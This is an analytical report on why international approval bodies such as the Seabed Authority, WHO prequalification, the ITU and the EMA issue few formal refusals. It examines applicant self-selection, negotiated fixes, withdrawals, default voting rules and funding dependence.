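A company that wants to explore the deep seabed must first find a sponsoring state. The sponsor answers for the company's conduct, so it has a reason to turn weak companies away, but there seems to be no public count of how often governments do so. A company needs only one government to agree. If each government had a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, and they decided independently, a company that approached ten of them would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding a sponsor.

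The seabed application fee is usually given as 500,000 dollars, a figure worth checking against the current regulations. The fee alone would keep out very few companies. If an exploration contract were worth 50 million dollars, paying the fee would make sense for any company with more than a 1 per cent chance of approval. Having to show that they have enough money and technical ability to explore probably deters many more.

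WHO's invitations to apply, by contrast, exclude products rather than weak manufacturers. An invitation specifies a product by features such as its active ingredient and dose, and any company that makes it can apply, however poor a manufacturer it is. Even an excellent manufacturer cannot apply with a different product. Rethink Priorities estimated that prequalification covers about 10 per cent of WHO's own list of essential medicines, so WHO never has to refuse anyone for the other 90 per cent.

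The manufacturer of a product against disease-carrying insects can contact WHO without an invitation, and together they work out which route the product should take. For some other product groups, WHO encourages or requires a meeting before submission. WHO holds these meetings to make applications run more smoothly, but a manufacturer may also learn there that its product has little chance of approval and drop out without appearing in the figures.

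WHO's current fee system dates from 2017, and Rethink Priorities couldn't establish whether the fees discourage manufacturers. Changes in the value of a listing may matter as much as the fees. National regulators that use WHO's assessment under a scheme for sharing it register a prequalified product in a median of 90 days, compared with about two years otherwise. Faster registration makes a listing worth more, which should also attract manufacturers less likely to pass.

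At least 50 makers of mpox tests had expressed interest but not sent WHO a dossier, which is the clearest sign of applicants dropping out early. Some may have realised that their tests weren't good enough. Others may have had good tests but decided that the market was too small.

### Satellite filings as a test

The ITU is the best place to test the effect of charges, because the same kind of charge seems to have deterred some applicants but not others. It bills satellite operators for the cost of processing their filings. Mario Maniewicz, Director of the Radiocommunication Bureau, told the Radio Regulations Board that these charges had once ended a similar backlog, according to the ITU minutes of March 2026. That backlog came from a surge in "paper" filings, which were for satellites that nobody was likely to build. The filings were for geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above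 one point on the equator.

He said the charges were not deterring unrealistic filings for very large constellations in other orbits, because the operators could easily afford them and were racing their rivals. One administration had filed for 200,000 satellites in late 2025, and another had said it would file for more. The Board agreed in its conclusions that the charging method did not discourage such filings.

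We would expect this from the decision rule. If a filing has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a constellation worth 10 billion dollars, it is worth 100 million dollars on average, so the operator has a reason to file at any charge below that. A higher charge would stop such filings, but it would also shut out every university and small company with a single satellite.

The timing of the bill weakens the deterrent further. The Bureau sends an invoice only after reviewing a filing and finding it receivable, and the operator then has six months to pay. By March 2026, the backlog had held up invoices worth about 3.8 million Swiss francs. An operator can therefore file first and decide later whether to pay or let the filing lapse.

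The Director was describing events from memory. He was also explaining a backlog for which the Bureau was facing criticism, which gave him a reason to stress the applicants' part in it. The minutes contain no count of geostationary filings before and after the charges began, and other changes may have helped end the earlier surge.

The Bureau also wouldn't necessarily refuse a speculative filing, because it checks filings against the treaty's rules, not whether the operator has the money to build its satellites. A carefully prepared filing for 200,000 satellites that will never fly might pass. So the ITU's experience supports the claim that charges can affect who applies, but we can learn little from it about whether they lower the refusal rate.

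### What would reveal self-selection

A single year's refusal rate can't show how many weak applicants stayed away. The best evidence would be a change in who applies after the fee, the standard or the value of approval changes.

The ITU may soon provide such a case. Its member states revised the charges in 2025 so that filings needing longer treatment cost more, and a senior Bureau official hoped this would lead to better filings. To check, the ITU would need to count filings by type of operator before and after the change, and record how many had defects. If operators of large constellations kept filing while small operators filed less, the new charges would be screening applicants by wealth instead of quality.

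If the International Seabed Authority approved a first mine, exploration contracts would probably become more valuable, since a contract gives its holder priority to mine the same area. Weaker companies might then start to apply. If the Authority refused them, that would suggest it had refused few applications before because weak applicants stayed away. If it approved them as readily as before, a more likely explanation would be that its standard is easy to meet.

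An experiment could test whether WHO's fees keep out weak applicants. Rethink Priorities suggests that outside funding could replace the fees and bring in more applications. A donor could choose 100 interested manufacturers, pick 50 at random and pay their fees. Suppose 10 of the 50 without support apply and 9 pass, while 20 of the 50 with support apply and 12 pass. The subsidy would then have brought in 10 extra applications, of which 3 passed, so the fee had been keeping out seven weak applications and three good ones.

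## Changes, withdrawals and delays before the formal decision

Applicants usually get several chances to fix a weak application before anyone votes on it. The approval body asks questions, and the applicant can answer them, change its plan, ask for more time or withdraw. The body formally refuses an application only if the applicant persists with a plan it still won't accept. Seabed and WHO records show that this questioning takes place, but not how many refusals it prevents. Records from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, are more informative because the agency publishes withdrawals as well as refusals.

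### Question rounds at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority's *Report and recommendations of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2012) covers an application from UK Seabed Resources, part of the American defence company Lockheed Martin. The Authority received the application on 23 May 2012, and the Commission took it up on 9 July. The company's chairman and a team that included a British government lawyer presented the plan and answered questions in person. The Commission then met in private, sent written questions and considered the replies. On 18 July, eight weeks after the application arrived, the Authority published the Commission's recommendation to approve it.

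The report does not reproduce the questions or the answers, and it mentions no change to the plan of work. The only documented change during the review is an updated sponsorship certificate from the British government, dated 11 July, and it isn't clear whether the Commission had asked for one. The case is therefore good evidence of how the questioning works, but it doesn't show that the questioning turned a likely refusal into an approval, because the plan may have been sound from the start.

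The company also received only about half of the 116,000 square kilometres in its application, because the rules required it to divide the area into two parts of equal estimated value so that the Authority could keep one. This reduction would have applied however strong the application was. The Commission chose the part with slightly denser nodules for the Authority.

Impossible Metals Bahrain's pending application has gone through more rounds of questions. According to the March and July editions of the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026), the company answered a first set of written questions on 3 March and appeared before the Commission two days later. The Commission sent more questions, and on 28 May the company submitted its answers and an updated application. In July the Commission postponed the case because of material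 changes involving a share transfer, the company's fundraising and its operating partner. The company said it would need some months to resolve them.

These changes affect whether the company can pay for its plan and carry it out, so a decision in July might well have gone against the company. The postponement gave the company time to fix its application, and the Commission did not have to oppose it.

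The Commission sometimes asks contractors for improvements after it has settled its recommendation, which is its main means of getting them. In March 2026, it reviewed six requests for contract extensions in two stages. It first considered whether each contractor had a good enough reason for not being ready to mine, and based its recommendation on that. It then reviewed the contractors' plans for the extension period and asked for more specific and measurable plans, better reporting of environmental data, and explanations for low spending and insufficient training at sea.

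The Commission recommended all six extensions and left the Secretary-General to settle the improvements with each contractor in an annex to the extension agreement. It handled the July requests, including the one from Nauru Ocean Resources, the same way. The Secretary-General can still press for a better plan, but a contractor that already has a favourable recommendation has less reason to make an expensive change.

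The Commission uses similar rounds of questions when it has doubts about existing contractors. In 2025 it identified nine that might not be meeting their obligations. By March 2026 one had satisfied the Commission, and the other eight received further questions. By July seven of those eight had also satisfied it, but a court case prevented it from reviewing the last one's answers. The contractors that satisfied the Commission did so with written responses, and only later annual reports would show whether they also did more work at sea.

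### A medicine's route through WHO

Manufacturers fix some problems before they apply to WHO. WHO holds pre-submission meetings, which are compulsory for manufacturers new to its medicines programme. It will also review the plan for a bioequivalence study before the study begins. Such a study tests whether the body absorbs a generic medicine in the same way as the original. Most regulators don't offer this review, according to *Prequalification Team* (Stahl, 2024), a presentation by the head of WHO's medicines assessments.

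Correcting a flaw in a study plan costs little, but a manufacturer that discovers the flaw after the study may have to pay for another one. Early advice could therefore prevent many refusals cheaply, and the prevented refusals would not appear in a count of applications.

Suppose a manufacturer submits a dossier to WHO for a generic tuberculosis tablet. WHO screens the dossier and sends it back because some storage data are missing. The manufacturer adds the data and resubmits. WHO's assessors then ask why it allows so much of a certain impurity, and the manufacturer lowers the limit. In a second round of questions, the assessors ask how it will test for that impurity. Meanwhile, inspectors visit the factory and find poor records of equipment cleaning. The manufacturer sends a plan to correct this, the inspectors return to check, and WHO lists the tablet.

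WHO could have refused this product at several points, but its statistics would show one approval. WHO does publish some indirect evidence of how much work manufacturers do during the process. Stahl's presentation divides the time to prequalification into WHO's time and the company's time. In 2024, WHO's time was under 270 days for 76 per cent of the medicines that passed a full assessment. The company's time includes answering questions and making corrections. A long company time could mean that WHO demanded a difficult change or that the company was slow.

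*WHO product review process needs better clarity* (Ravelo, 2022) reported WHO's response to the outside review that had criticised its lack of data. Rogério Gaspar, WHO's director of regulation and prequalification, said WHO could not publish some data because they contained communications with manufacturers and regulators. That is a reasonable argument for keeping those communications private, but a weaker one against publishing how many rounds of questions each type of product needs or what share of factories need a second inspection.

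Gaspar also objected that the review had examined only 26 of the 1,125 products WHO had prequalified. All 26 had passed, however, so a larger sample of prequalified products would still have included no failed applications.

### Withdrawals at the European Medicines Agency

The EMA's human medicines committee gives an opinion on whether to authorise a medicine, and the European Commission then makes the binding decision, which nearly always follows that opinion. The standard assessment takes up to 210 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. The committee sends a full list of questions at about day 120 and, if necessary, a list of outstanding issues at about day 180. A company therefore has a good idea of the committee's view before the vote and can withdraw its application.

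The committee recommended 89 medicines for authorisation in 2022, 77 in 2023 and 114 in 2024. In most years it has issued fewer than ten negative opinions, and withdrawals have outnumbered them. A refusal rate based only on opinions therefore usually leaves out most applications that end without approval.

When a company withdraws, the EMA publishes its letter and an explanation of how far the assessment had got. The letters are often vague. Some companies cite a change in business strategy, while others admit that they don't have time to produce the extra data the committee wants. The EMA's explanation is usually more useful because it can include the committee's provisional opinion, for example that the medicine could not have been authorised on the evidence so far.

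Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is an unusually clear case. The committee gave a negative opinion in December 2021, and Biogen asked it to look again. In April 2022, before any final refusal, Biogen withdrew the application, saying its contacts with the committee had indicated that the data would not be enough for a positive opinion.

A researcher could use these documents to sort withdrawn EMA applications into those that would probably have been refused and those that wouldn't. Many medicines that are eventually approved face major objections at day 120, so a withdrawal at that point is weak evidence that the committee would have refused. A withdrawal after day 180 with serious objections still unresolved is much stronger evidence.

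WHO and the Seabed Authority could publish the same kind of explanation. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a company withdrew because its product was unsafe or because it ran out of money.

### Two long delays at the Seabed Authority

In April 2008, the International Seabed Authority received applications from Nauru Ocean Resources, sponsored by Nauru, and Tonga Offshore Mining, sponsored by Tonga. Each company wanted to explore about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. The Commission did not finish reviewing the applications that year. According to the Authority's record from the time, the companies asked the Commission to postpone them in a letter of 5 May 2009.

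A legal question then held up progress. Nauru wanted to know how much responsibility a sponsoring state would bear if its company damaged the seabed, and the Authority's Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion. The Chamber answered on 1 February 2011 that a sponsor must have suitable laws and supervise its company properly, but is not automatically liable for everything the company does. It applied the same basic standard to rich and poor states.

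Nauru's company submitted an updated application that June, which the International Seabed Authority's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2011) summarises. The Council approved both companies' plans on 19 July 2011, 39 months after they applied. Nauru's company signed its contract three days later. Tonga's company signed in January 2012, which may be why the Tongan approval is sometimes listed under that year.

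The approvals weren't a formality even then. According to a foreign ministry statement in the Pacific Community's *Approval for mining plan*, several prominent countries had opposed the applications from Nauru and Tonga at length, unlike those from China and Russia. An earlier vote might have gone worse for Nauru and Tonga, though there is no direct evidence that the Council would have refused them.

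During the delay, the Chamber clarified the law and Nauru's company revised its application. Judging how much the revision mattered would require comparing the 2008 and 2011 versions. The Chamber's opinion also helped later applicants. In 2012, UK Seabed Resources cited it and pointed to British seabed mining laws from 1981 and 1984.

India applied in January 2024 to explore for cobalt-rich crusts on 3,000 square kilometres of the Afanasy Nikitin Seamount, an underwater mountain in the Indian Ocean. The International Seabed Authority's *Application for approval of a plan of work for exploration* (2024) records that the whole area lies inside a continental shelf claim by Sri Lanka. If the claim succeeds, the seamount will fall under Sri Lanka's jurisdiction, so the Authority will have no power to let anyone explore it.

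The Authority's Commission spotted the overlap itself and asked India about it on 7 March. India said it would reply after the meeting, and did so on 28 May. In the meantime, Sri Lanka had asked the Authority to hold off until a separate UN body, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf, made its final recommendations. In July, the Authority's Commission concluded that it could not consider the application until the limits of the shelf were settled.

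The Daily Mirror's *Cobalt Conundrum* dates Sri Lanka's claim to 2009, so the claim had been pending for about 15 years when the Commission made India wait for it. In September 2026, *Cobalt, Continental Shelf, And Cul De Sac* (Giridhar, 2026) described the deposit as frozen for more than two years.

At about the same time, India also applied to explore 10,000 square kilometres for sulphides, and the Council approved that plan in July 2024. The applicant and the reviewers were the same, so India's finances or competence are unlikely to explain the different outcomes. The main obstacle seems to be the location.

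A better plan of work wouldn't solve this problem. India could look for crusts elsewhere or try to reach an agreement with Sri Lanka, but the Authority can't negotiate away another state's claim. This isn't a formal refusal, because the Authority has not judged the plan and the application can resume if the limits are settled in India's favour. For now, India can't explore the seamount, just as it couldn't after a refusal.

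### When an applicant will accept a fix

An applicant that can fix the problem must still decide whether the fix is worth the cost. Let *V* be the value of approval, *q* the applicant's estimate of the chance of refusal, and *F* the cost of the fix. If the fix makes approval certain, the applicant ends up with *V* − *F*. If it changes nothing, it can expect (1 − *q*)*V*. It should therefore accept the fix if *F* < *qV*.

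| Perceived chance of refusal | Most it would pay if approval is worth 20 million | Most it would pay if approval is worth 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.2 million | 1 million |
| 5 per cent | 1 million | 5 million |
| 30 per cent | 6 million | 30 million |
| 80 per cent | 16 million | 80 million |

If applicants expect a body to refuse only 1 per cent of applications, it can get them to correct documents or add a little monitoring. It can't get a company to spend 5 million dollars on a better environmental survey if approval is worth only 20 million. So a low refusal rate is compatible with strict negotiation only if applicants believe that the body would refuse their plans if left unchanged.

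The chance of refusal that matters is the one an applicant faces if it does not fix its application, which may be much higher than the body's published refusal rate. A body could threaten to refuse 30 per cent of applications, negotiate a fix for each, and never record a refusal. It is difficult to keep the threat believable, however. The seabed contractors that have received several extensions have little reason to expect a refusal, whatever the Commission writes in its questions.

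A fix that only reduces the risk of refusal is worth less to the applicant. Lowering the chance from 30 to 10 per cent is worth 20 per cent of *V*, or 4 million in the first example. Some fixes also benefit the applicant in other ways. A seabed company will need good environmental data if it later applies to mine, so it may accept a survey that costs more than *qV*. A body can therefore obtain some improvements without much threat of refusal, but these tend to be changes the applicant had its own reasons to make.

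Delay can also put pressure on applicants. Suppose approval loses 10 per cent of its value each year the applicant has to wait. A two-year delay then reduces the value of a 20 million approval to 16.2 million, so the applicant would pay up to 3.8 million to avoid it. That is 19 times what it would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of refusal. A body that finds it hard to refuse applications can therefore still get substantial changes by delaying its decision. But if the delay is due to a staff shortage, it also hurts good applicants, who can't avoid it by improving their plans.

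The same reasoning helps explain why withdrawals can outnumber refusals. A public refusal may damage a company's reputation with investors or other regulators. Suppose approval is worth *V*, this damage is *R*, and the chance of refusal is *q*. Ignoring the cost of continuing, the company should withdraw when its expected gain, (1 − *q*)*V*, is smaller than its expected loss, *qR*. If *V* is 20 million and *R* is 5 million, that happens when the chance of refusal exceeds 80 per cent. A body that signals more clearly that it will refuse may therefore need to issue fewer refusals. If it also publishes withdrawals with its provisional opinion, as the EMA does, withdrawing protects the company's reputation less, and more companies may wait for the vote.

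### Telling real fixes from cosmetic ones

The way to tell whether negotiation improved an application is to compare what the applicant filed with what the body approved. A longer document isn't necessarily a better plan. I would ask four things about each change:

- Does it alter what the applicant will do, or only how the application describes it?
- Does it address the problem that might have led to refusal?
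- Is it binding, for example as a term of the contract or a limit on who can use the medicine?
- Would the applicant have done it anyway, or would the rules have required it of everyone?

| Case | Change before approval | Was it a real fix? |
|---|---|---|
| UK Seabed Resources, 2012 | Updated sponsorship certificate, no reported change to the plan | No sign of one |
| Nauru Ocean Resources, 2008 to 2011 | Updated application after a delay | Unclear without comparing the two versions |
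| Seabed contract extensions, 2026 | Improvements to the work programme left for an annex | Depends on what the annexes require |
| Lecanemab at the EMA, 2024 | Fewer patients eligible for treatment | Yes |

Lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, passes the test most clearly. The EMA's committee gave a negative opinion in July 2024 because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. The company asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee supported the drug for a narrower group, which excluded people with two copies of a gene variant that makes these side effects more likely. The restriction reduced the company's market and directly addressed the danger that had led to the negative opinion.

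Comparing a request with what was approved is easier when both are numerical, as when the parties to the Montreal Protocol approve fewer tonnes than a state requested, or the Radio Regulations Board grants a shorter satellite extension. But the size of a cut can overstate what the state gave up. A state that needs 60 tonnes and expects a 40 per cent cut may ask for 100 and, if the cut is made, still get all it needs. Researchers should therefore also compare the approved amount with earlier use or an independent estimate.

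The public record is fuller for EU merger control. Companies planning large mergers must notify the European Commission, which can approve the deal, prohibit it, or approve it on conditions known as remedies, such as selling a factory or a brand. From 1990 to the end of 2023, companies notified just over 9,000 mergers. The Commission prohibited a little over 30, or about one in 300. It approved roughly one in 20 with remedies, and companies withdrew about 200 notifications, some of which they later filed again.

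Remedies were therefore more than ten times as common as prohibitions. The Commission publishes its decisions and the commitments companies make, so outsiders can check what a company had to give up and whether the Commission rejected its offer. In 2019, for example, Siemens and Alstom offered to sell some of their railway businesses to save their merger, but the Commission decided this wasn't enough and prohibited the deal.

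## Voting rules that decide what happens when members disagree

Negotiation doesn't settle every dispute, and some applications come to a vote while members still disagree. The default outcome, or what happens without a decision, then determines which side has to find the votes. The regimes in this comparison use three designs:

- Approved unless blocked: opponents must find enough votes to stop the application. The International Seabed Authority works this way once its Legal and Technical Commission has recommended a plan of work.
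- Refused unless approved: supporters must find enough votes to pass the application. CITES works this way, as do WTO waivers and Montreal Protocol exemptions.
- Recorded despite objection: the applicant can go ahead without the agreement of every affected state, but gets weaker rights. The ITU does this for some satellite filings.

Suppose 36 members vote on an application, 20 for it and 16 against, and the threshold is two thirds, or 24 votes. The application succeeds if 24 votes are needed to refuse it, but fails if they are needed to approve it.

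### How the seabed rule works

The seabed rule is in section 3, paragraph 11 of the annex to the treaty that changed the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). The text in Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) sets out these steps:

1. The Commission decides whether to recommend the plan of work. If it votes, a simple majority of the members present and voting is enough.
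2. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless it votes to disapprove. Disapproval needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and also a majority of those voting in each of the Council's chambers.
3. If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, the plan counts as approved. The Council can set a longer period.
4. If the Council disapproves the plan, any dispute about that decision goes to the Convention's procedures for settling disputes.

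The chambers are groups of states with similar interests. One has four large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed. Another has four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed activities, and a third has four major exporters of the same minerals mined on land. The developing states that hold most of the other 24 seats form a single large chamber. Developed states with a regional seat belong to no chamber, so their votes count only towards the two-thirds majority.

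If all 36 Council members vote, opponents need 24 votes to reject a plan. They also need a majority in each small chamber, which means three of its four votes. Two supporters in the same small chamber, less than 6 per cent of the Council, can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members oppose.

Two members of a four-member chamber can block disapproval of a plan, because paragraph 11 requires a majority in each chamber to vote for disapproval. Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, put the number at three because he treated disapproval like any other substantive decision, which a chamber can stop only if a majority of its members oppose it.

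The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American non-profit organisation, told Council members that two abstentions in a small chamber would save a plan just as two votes for it would. That is probably wrong, because UN bodies normally treat members who abstain as not voting. If two members of a four-member chamber abstained and the other two voted to disapprove, the chamber would have disapproved unanimously. If the other two split, the one vote for the plan would save it.

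The small chambers can protect a plan that most Council members oppose. Suppose each member independently has an 80 per cent chance of opposing a plan. The chance that at least three of the four members in one small chamber oppose it is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 82 per cent. The chance that this happens in all three small chambers is 0.82³, or 55 per cent. The plan would therefore survive at least 45 per cent of the time.

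| Chance that each member opposes the plan | Highest possible chance of disapproval |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 85 per cent |

States in the same chamber share interests, so their votes are not independent. The four investors, for example, might all want to protect the principle that qualified applicants get contracts. Paragraph 11 also doesn't stop a state from voting on a plan from a company it sponsors, so a sponsor with a seat in a small chamber would need only one ally there to block a refusal.

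The Council can extend the 60-day limit, which weakens it. The law professor Hervé Ascensio considers an extension a procedural question, so a simple majority could grant one. He gave this view in a legal note for Greenpeace France, which Greenpeace International (2023) attached to a submission to the Authority. On that reading, 19 of the 36 members could delay a plan that they couldn't refuse. Ascensio adds that repeated extensions amounting to a moratorium would defeat the purpose of the rule. Even so, opponents who can't win a vote to disapprove have a reason to ask for more time, which would add to the deferrals, not the refusals.

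### When the Commission does not recommend approval

The default reverses if the Commission recommends disapproval or makes no recommendation. The Council can still approve the plan under its ordinary rule for substantive decisions. If members can't reach a consensus, approval needs two thirds of those voting, and a majority in any one chamber can block it. Three members of a small chamber could stop a plan that the other 33 support.

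| Members for the plan | Members against | If the Commission recommended approval | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 2 | Approved | Approved |
| 23 | 13 | Approved | Not approved |
| 13 | 23 | Approved | Not approved |
| 12 | 24 | Disapproved, if each chamber has a majority against | Not approved |
| 2, both in the same small chamber | 34 | Approved | Not approved |
| 1 | 35 | Disapproved | Not approved |

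If all members vote and between 13 and 23 of them support the plan, the Commission's recommendation decides the outcome. With 2 to 12 supporters, it may still decide the outcome, depending on which chambers those supporters sit in. The Commission can decide by a simple majority, so one expert's vote could settle a question that deeply divides the Council.

The default also doesn't help an applicant until the Commission has finished. Paragraph 11 sets a time limit for the Council but none for the Commission. India's application for cobalt-rich crusts has been stuck at the Commission since 2024, and it can't be approved by default while it remains there.

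Council members argued over this in 2023. Under another part of the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can demand that the Council finish its mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider the application anyway. Nauru did so in June 2021, and by early 2023 the rules were still far from ready. If the Commission had recommended a mining plan, two votes might have been enough to secure its approval.

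Germany and the Netherlands proposed that the Council tell the Commission not to recommend approval or disapproval while there were no rules. The Commission would send a report instead, and supporters of the plan would need a two-thirds majority to approve it. According to Pew's notes, a dozen states backed ideas of this kind, including Brazil, Chile and France. Nine had concerns, including Australia, China, Japan and Nauru. Some thought the Council would be interfering with work that the treaty gives to the Commission, and China and Norway stressed the Commission's independence.

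Pew replied that the treaty describes the Commission as an organ of the Council and lets the Council give it directives. Ascensio reached a similar conclusion, arguing that the Commission can't properly judge a mining plan, especially its environmental effects, until the Council has set the standards. Both arguments come from documents written to prevent early mining. But a weakness in the other side's case is that a technical body would in effect be making policy if the Commission had to invent the standards and the Council could hardly overrule it.

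In March 2023 the Council agreed by consensus that the Commission is not obliged to recommend approval or disapproval, but did not bar it from doing so. States on both sides put a lot of effort into this question, which suggests they thought the default mattered.

### Satellite filings recorded despite an objection

The ITU's rules for satellite filings avoid the choice between approval and refusal in many disputed cases. Under the version of the ITU's *Notification and recording of frequency assignments* that followed the 2015 conference, an administration can notify the ITU and state that coordination failed, even if some countries won't agree during coordination. The Radiocommunication Bureau then examines how likely harmful interference is.

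If the finding is unfavourable, the Bureau returns the notice. The administration can then resubmit it under provision 11.41, insist on reconsideration, and declare that it tried to coordinate without success. The Bureau must then record the frequencies and the names of the administrations whose systems led to the unfavourable finding. The administration keeps its original date only if it resubmits within six months.

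The entry gives the new satellite weaker rights against those named administrations. If the satellite causes harmful interference to their systems, its administration must end the interference immediately after receiving a report. If the interference continues, the Bureau takes the case to the Radio Regulations Board, which can cancel the entry.

Suppose France files for a new satellite and Brazil won't agree to it. The Bureau finds that interference with a Brazilian satellite is likely and returns the notice. France resubmits it, and the Bureau records the French satellite with a note naming Brazil. France can operate the satellite, but it has to stop any actual interference with the Brazilian one, however much it has spent on its own satellite.

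The entry is still useful because, when the Bureau examines later filings for interference, it counts systems recorded under 11.41 among those that a new system might disturb. The French satellite would therefore have some protection against a Japanese one filed two years later, though not against the Brazilian one. France's position against Brazil can also improve, because the Bureau removes the note if the two countries later complete coordination, and reviews the finding if Brazil doesn't put its frequencies into use within the time limit.

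This is far from a refusal, though it is also quite different from a favourable entry, which brings full international recognition according to APT's *Registration of Frequency Assignments in the ITU Master International Frequency Register (MIFR)* (2025), a report for South Asian regulators. In a circular on approaching deadlines, the ITU openly lists 11.41 among the provisions that administrations can ask the Bureau to apply when they haven't obtained every agreement.

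Provision 11.41 applies after an unfavourable finding on the likelihood of interference, not when a notice conflicts with an agreed frequency plan. If a use breaks the treaty's table of permitted uses, an administration that undertakes not to interfere with conforming systems gets an entry for information only, with no protection from those systems.

Someone counting ITU refusals could therefore count the same satellite twice, once as a returned notice and once as a recorded one. If most administrations resubmit, the Bureau could issue many unfavourable findings and still leave very few satellites unrecorded. The Bureau could presumably work out from its own register how often administrations resubmit.

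### Bodies where approval needs agreement

At CITES, a proposal to change the species lists needs support from two thirds of the members that vote for or against it. If it falls short, the old listing stays. The rule therefore favours existing restrictions, making it just as hard to tighten controls as to loosen them.

The WTO's treaty allows members to grant waivers by a three-quarters majority, but in practice they decide by consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. A member that is absent or silent therefore doesn't block a waiver. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also decide on exemptions by consensus in practice. In both cases, one determined state can hold up an application, and the applicant gets no waiver or exemption without agreement.

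| Regime | Who has to find the votes? | What happens without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed plan, recommended by the Commission | Opponents | Approved |
| Seabed plan, not recommended | Supporters | Not approved |
| Satellite filing with likely interference | Nobody | Recorded with weaker rights if resubmitted |
| CITES proposal | Supporters | The old listing stays |
| WTO waiver | Supporters, and nobody may object | No waiver |
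| Montreal Protocol exemption | Supporters, and nobody may object | No exemption |

### Does the default explain the low refusal rate?

If the default explained how often bodies refuse, we would expect few refusals at the Seabed Authority and many at CITES, at the WTO and under the Montreal Protocol. CITES members have, as expected, rejected several well-known requests to loosen controls. In 2010, Zambia asked for looser controls on its elephants, having dropped its request to sell ivory. The vote was about 55 to 36 in favour, but the proposal failed because 60 per cent is less than the required two thirds. If opponents had needed two thirds to block it, the proposal would have passed easily.

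The ivory and rhino horn proposals of 2022 are weaker evidence that the voting rule affects the outcome. Most members opposed them, and they lost by such large margins that they would probably have failed even if blocking them had required a two-thirds vote.

Under the Montreal Protocol, any party could have blocked the exemptions for methyl bromide, yet the parties granted most of what states nominated, often after some cuts. If each of 190 parties independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a nomination, only about 15 per cent of nominations would pass. Consensus can work in such a large group only if states almost never block decisions, or if they settle their objections beforehand.

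The parties failed to agree on the first large round of these exemptions in November 2003. At an extraordinary meeting in March 2004, they granted exemptions with limits on new production of the pesticide. The default gave critics some bargaining power, which they seem to have used to reduce the amounts instead of refusing the nominations. WTO members also regularly grant routine waivers by consensus, although they could not agree to the broad waiver for COVID-19 products.

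So a rule that blocks approval when members disagree doesn't guarantee many refusals. The seabed record also raises the question of whether the Council would have refused anyone under a different rule. In 2020, during the pandemic, it approved Blue Minerals Jamaica's plan through a silence procedure, in which a decision passes if no member objects before a deadline. The plan would also have passed under a consensus rule if members had behaved the same way.

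If a member knows it can't find the 24 votes and the majority in every chamber needed to reject a plan, it has little reason to object publicly and annoy the applicant's sponsor. Under a consensus rule, the same member could stop the plan alone and might speak up. Approval by default can therefore prevent refusals without anyone voting, and a long series of unanimous approvals doesn't rule that out. Private statements or negotiating records would be better evidence than the decisions of whether members had objections.

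The seabed criteria also favour approval, whatever the voting rule. Oxman explains that the 1994 Agreement removed the provisions for choosing between qualified applicants, so the Authority must approve any application that meets its criteria. A contractor that has made good-faith efforts is also entitled to an extension if economic conditions don't yet justify mining. A Council that followed these criteria would approve nearly all qualified applicants even if supporters had to gather the votes.

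States also choose voting rules that suit the outcome they want, so comparisons between bodies are hard to interpret. The United States had refused to sign the 1982 Convention partly because it gave American companies no assurance of a contract. Oxman describes the 1994 voting rules as part of the response. A UN note from the negotiations in 1992, which Pew quotes, calls for a procedure that would not deny access to applicants the Commission had found qualified. If governments wanted companies to get contracts, that could explain both the rule and the approvals.

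The tilt towards approval was partly a concession to Washington, but the 1982 text already favoured it. The Council could then disapprove a recommended plan only by consensus, not counting the applicant's own state or sponsor, so one other friendly member could have saved any such plan. The 1994 rule made refusal easier, though still much harder than under an ordinary vote.

A voting rule can also stay in force after the states that made it change their minds. Many governments that accepted the 1994 Agreement now want to stop or postpone mining, but the two-thirds and chamber requirements for refusing a plan haven't changed. If the Commission recommended a mining plan that most of the Council opposed, we could separate the effect of the rule from what states want. If the plan were approved, that would be strong evidence that approval by default matters. If the Council refused it, or if opponents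 persuaded the Commission to make no recommendation, the rule would look like a smaller obstacle than one would expect from the majorities it requires.

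## Dependence on fees, applicants and their data

Voting rules matter less if the people running an approval body don't want to refuse anyone. They may be reluctant because the body depends on its applicants. It may get part of its funding from them, or need a steady flow of applications to justify its staff and existence. It may know little about an activity beyond what applicants report. And the experts qualified to judge an application may work for applicants or the states that sponsor them.

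### Who pays for the three bodies

Contractors pay the International Seabed Authority an annual charge for each exploration contract. The Authority introduced the charge to cover the cost of supervising contracts and reviewing contractors' annual reports (International Seabed Authority, 2013). The shares below are calculated from the Authority's *Status of overhead charges for the administration and supervision of contracts* (2025) and later budget papers.

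| Year | Contracts | Annual charge per contract | Contractors' share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 11 | 47,000 dollars | 7 per cent |
| 2017 | 27 | 47,000 dollars | About 14 per cent |
| 2019 | 29 | 60,000 dollars | 18 per cent |
| 2021 | 29 | 60,000 dollars | About 19 per cent |
| 2027–2028 | 31 | 100,000 dollars | About 20 per cent |

The Authority's own figures are 18 per cent for 2017 and 25 per cent for 2021, but they use charges that had not yet taken effect. The charge rose to 80,000 dollars only in January 2022 (International Seabed Authority, 2021). The 2013 figure is also too high if some contractors didn't pay. A year later, the Authority was still urging contractors who were "considering their position" to accept the charge.

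The International Seabed Authority (2025) set the charge at 100,000 dollars from January 2027. In May 2026, it expected the charge to raise 6.2 million dollars over two years, which matches 31 contracts each paying it annually (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The revised budget for those years is 30.7 million dollars, according to a July paper (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Member states pay nearly all the rest, often late. By mid-June, they had paid about two thirds of their 2026 contributions, and 49 states were at least two years behind, according to the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026).

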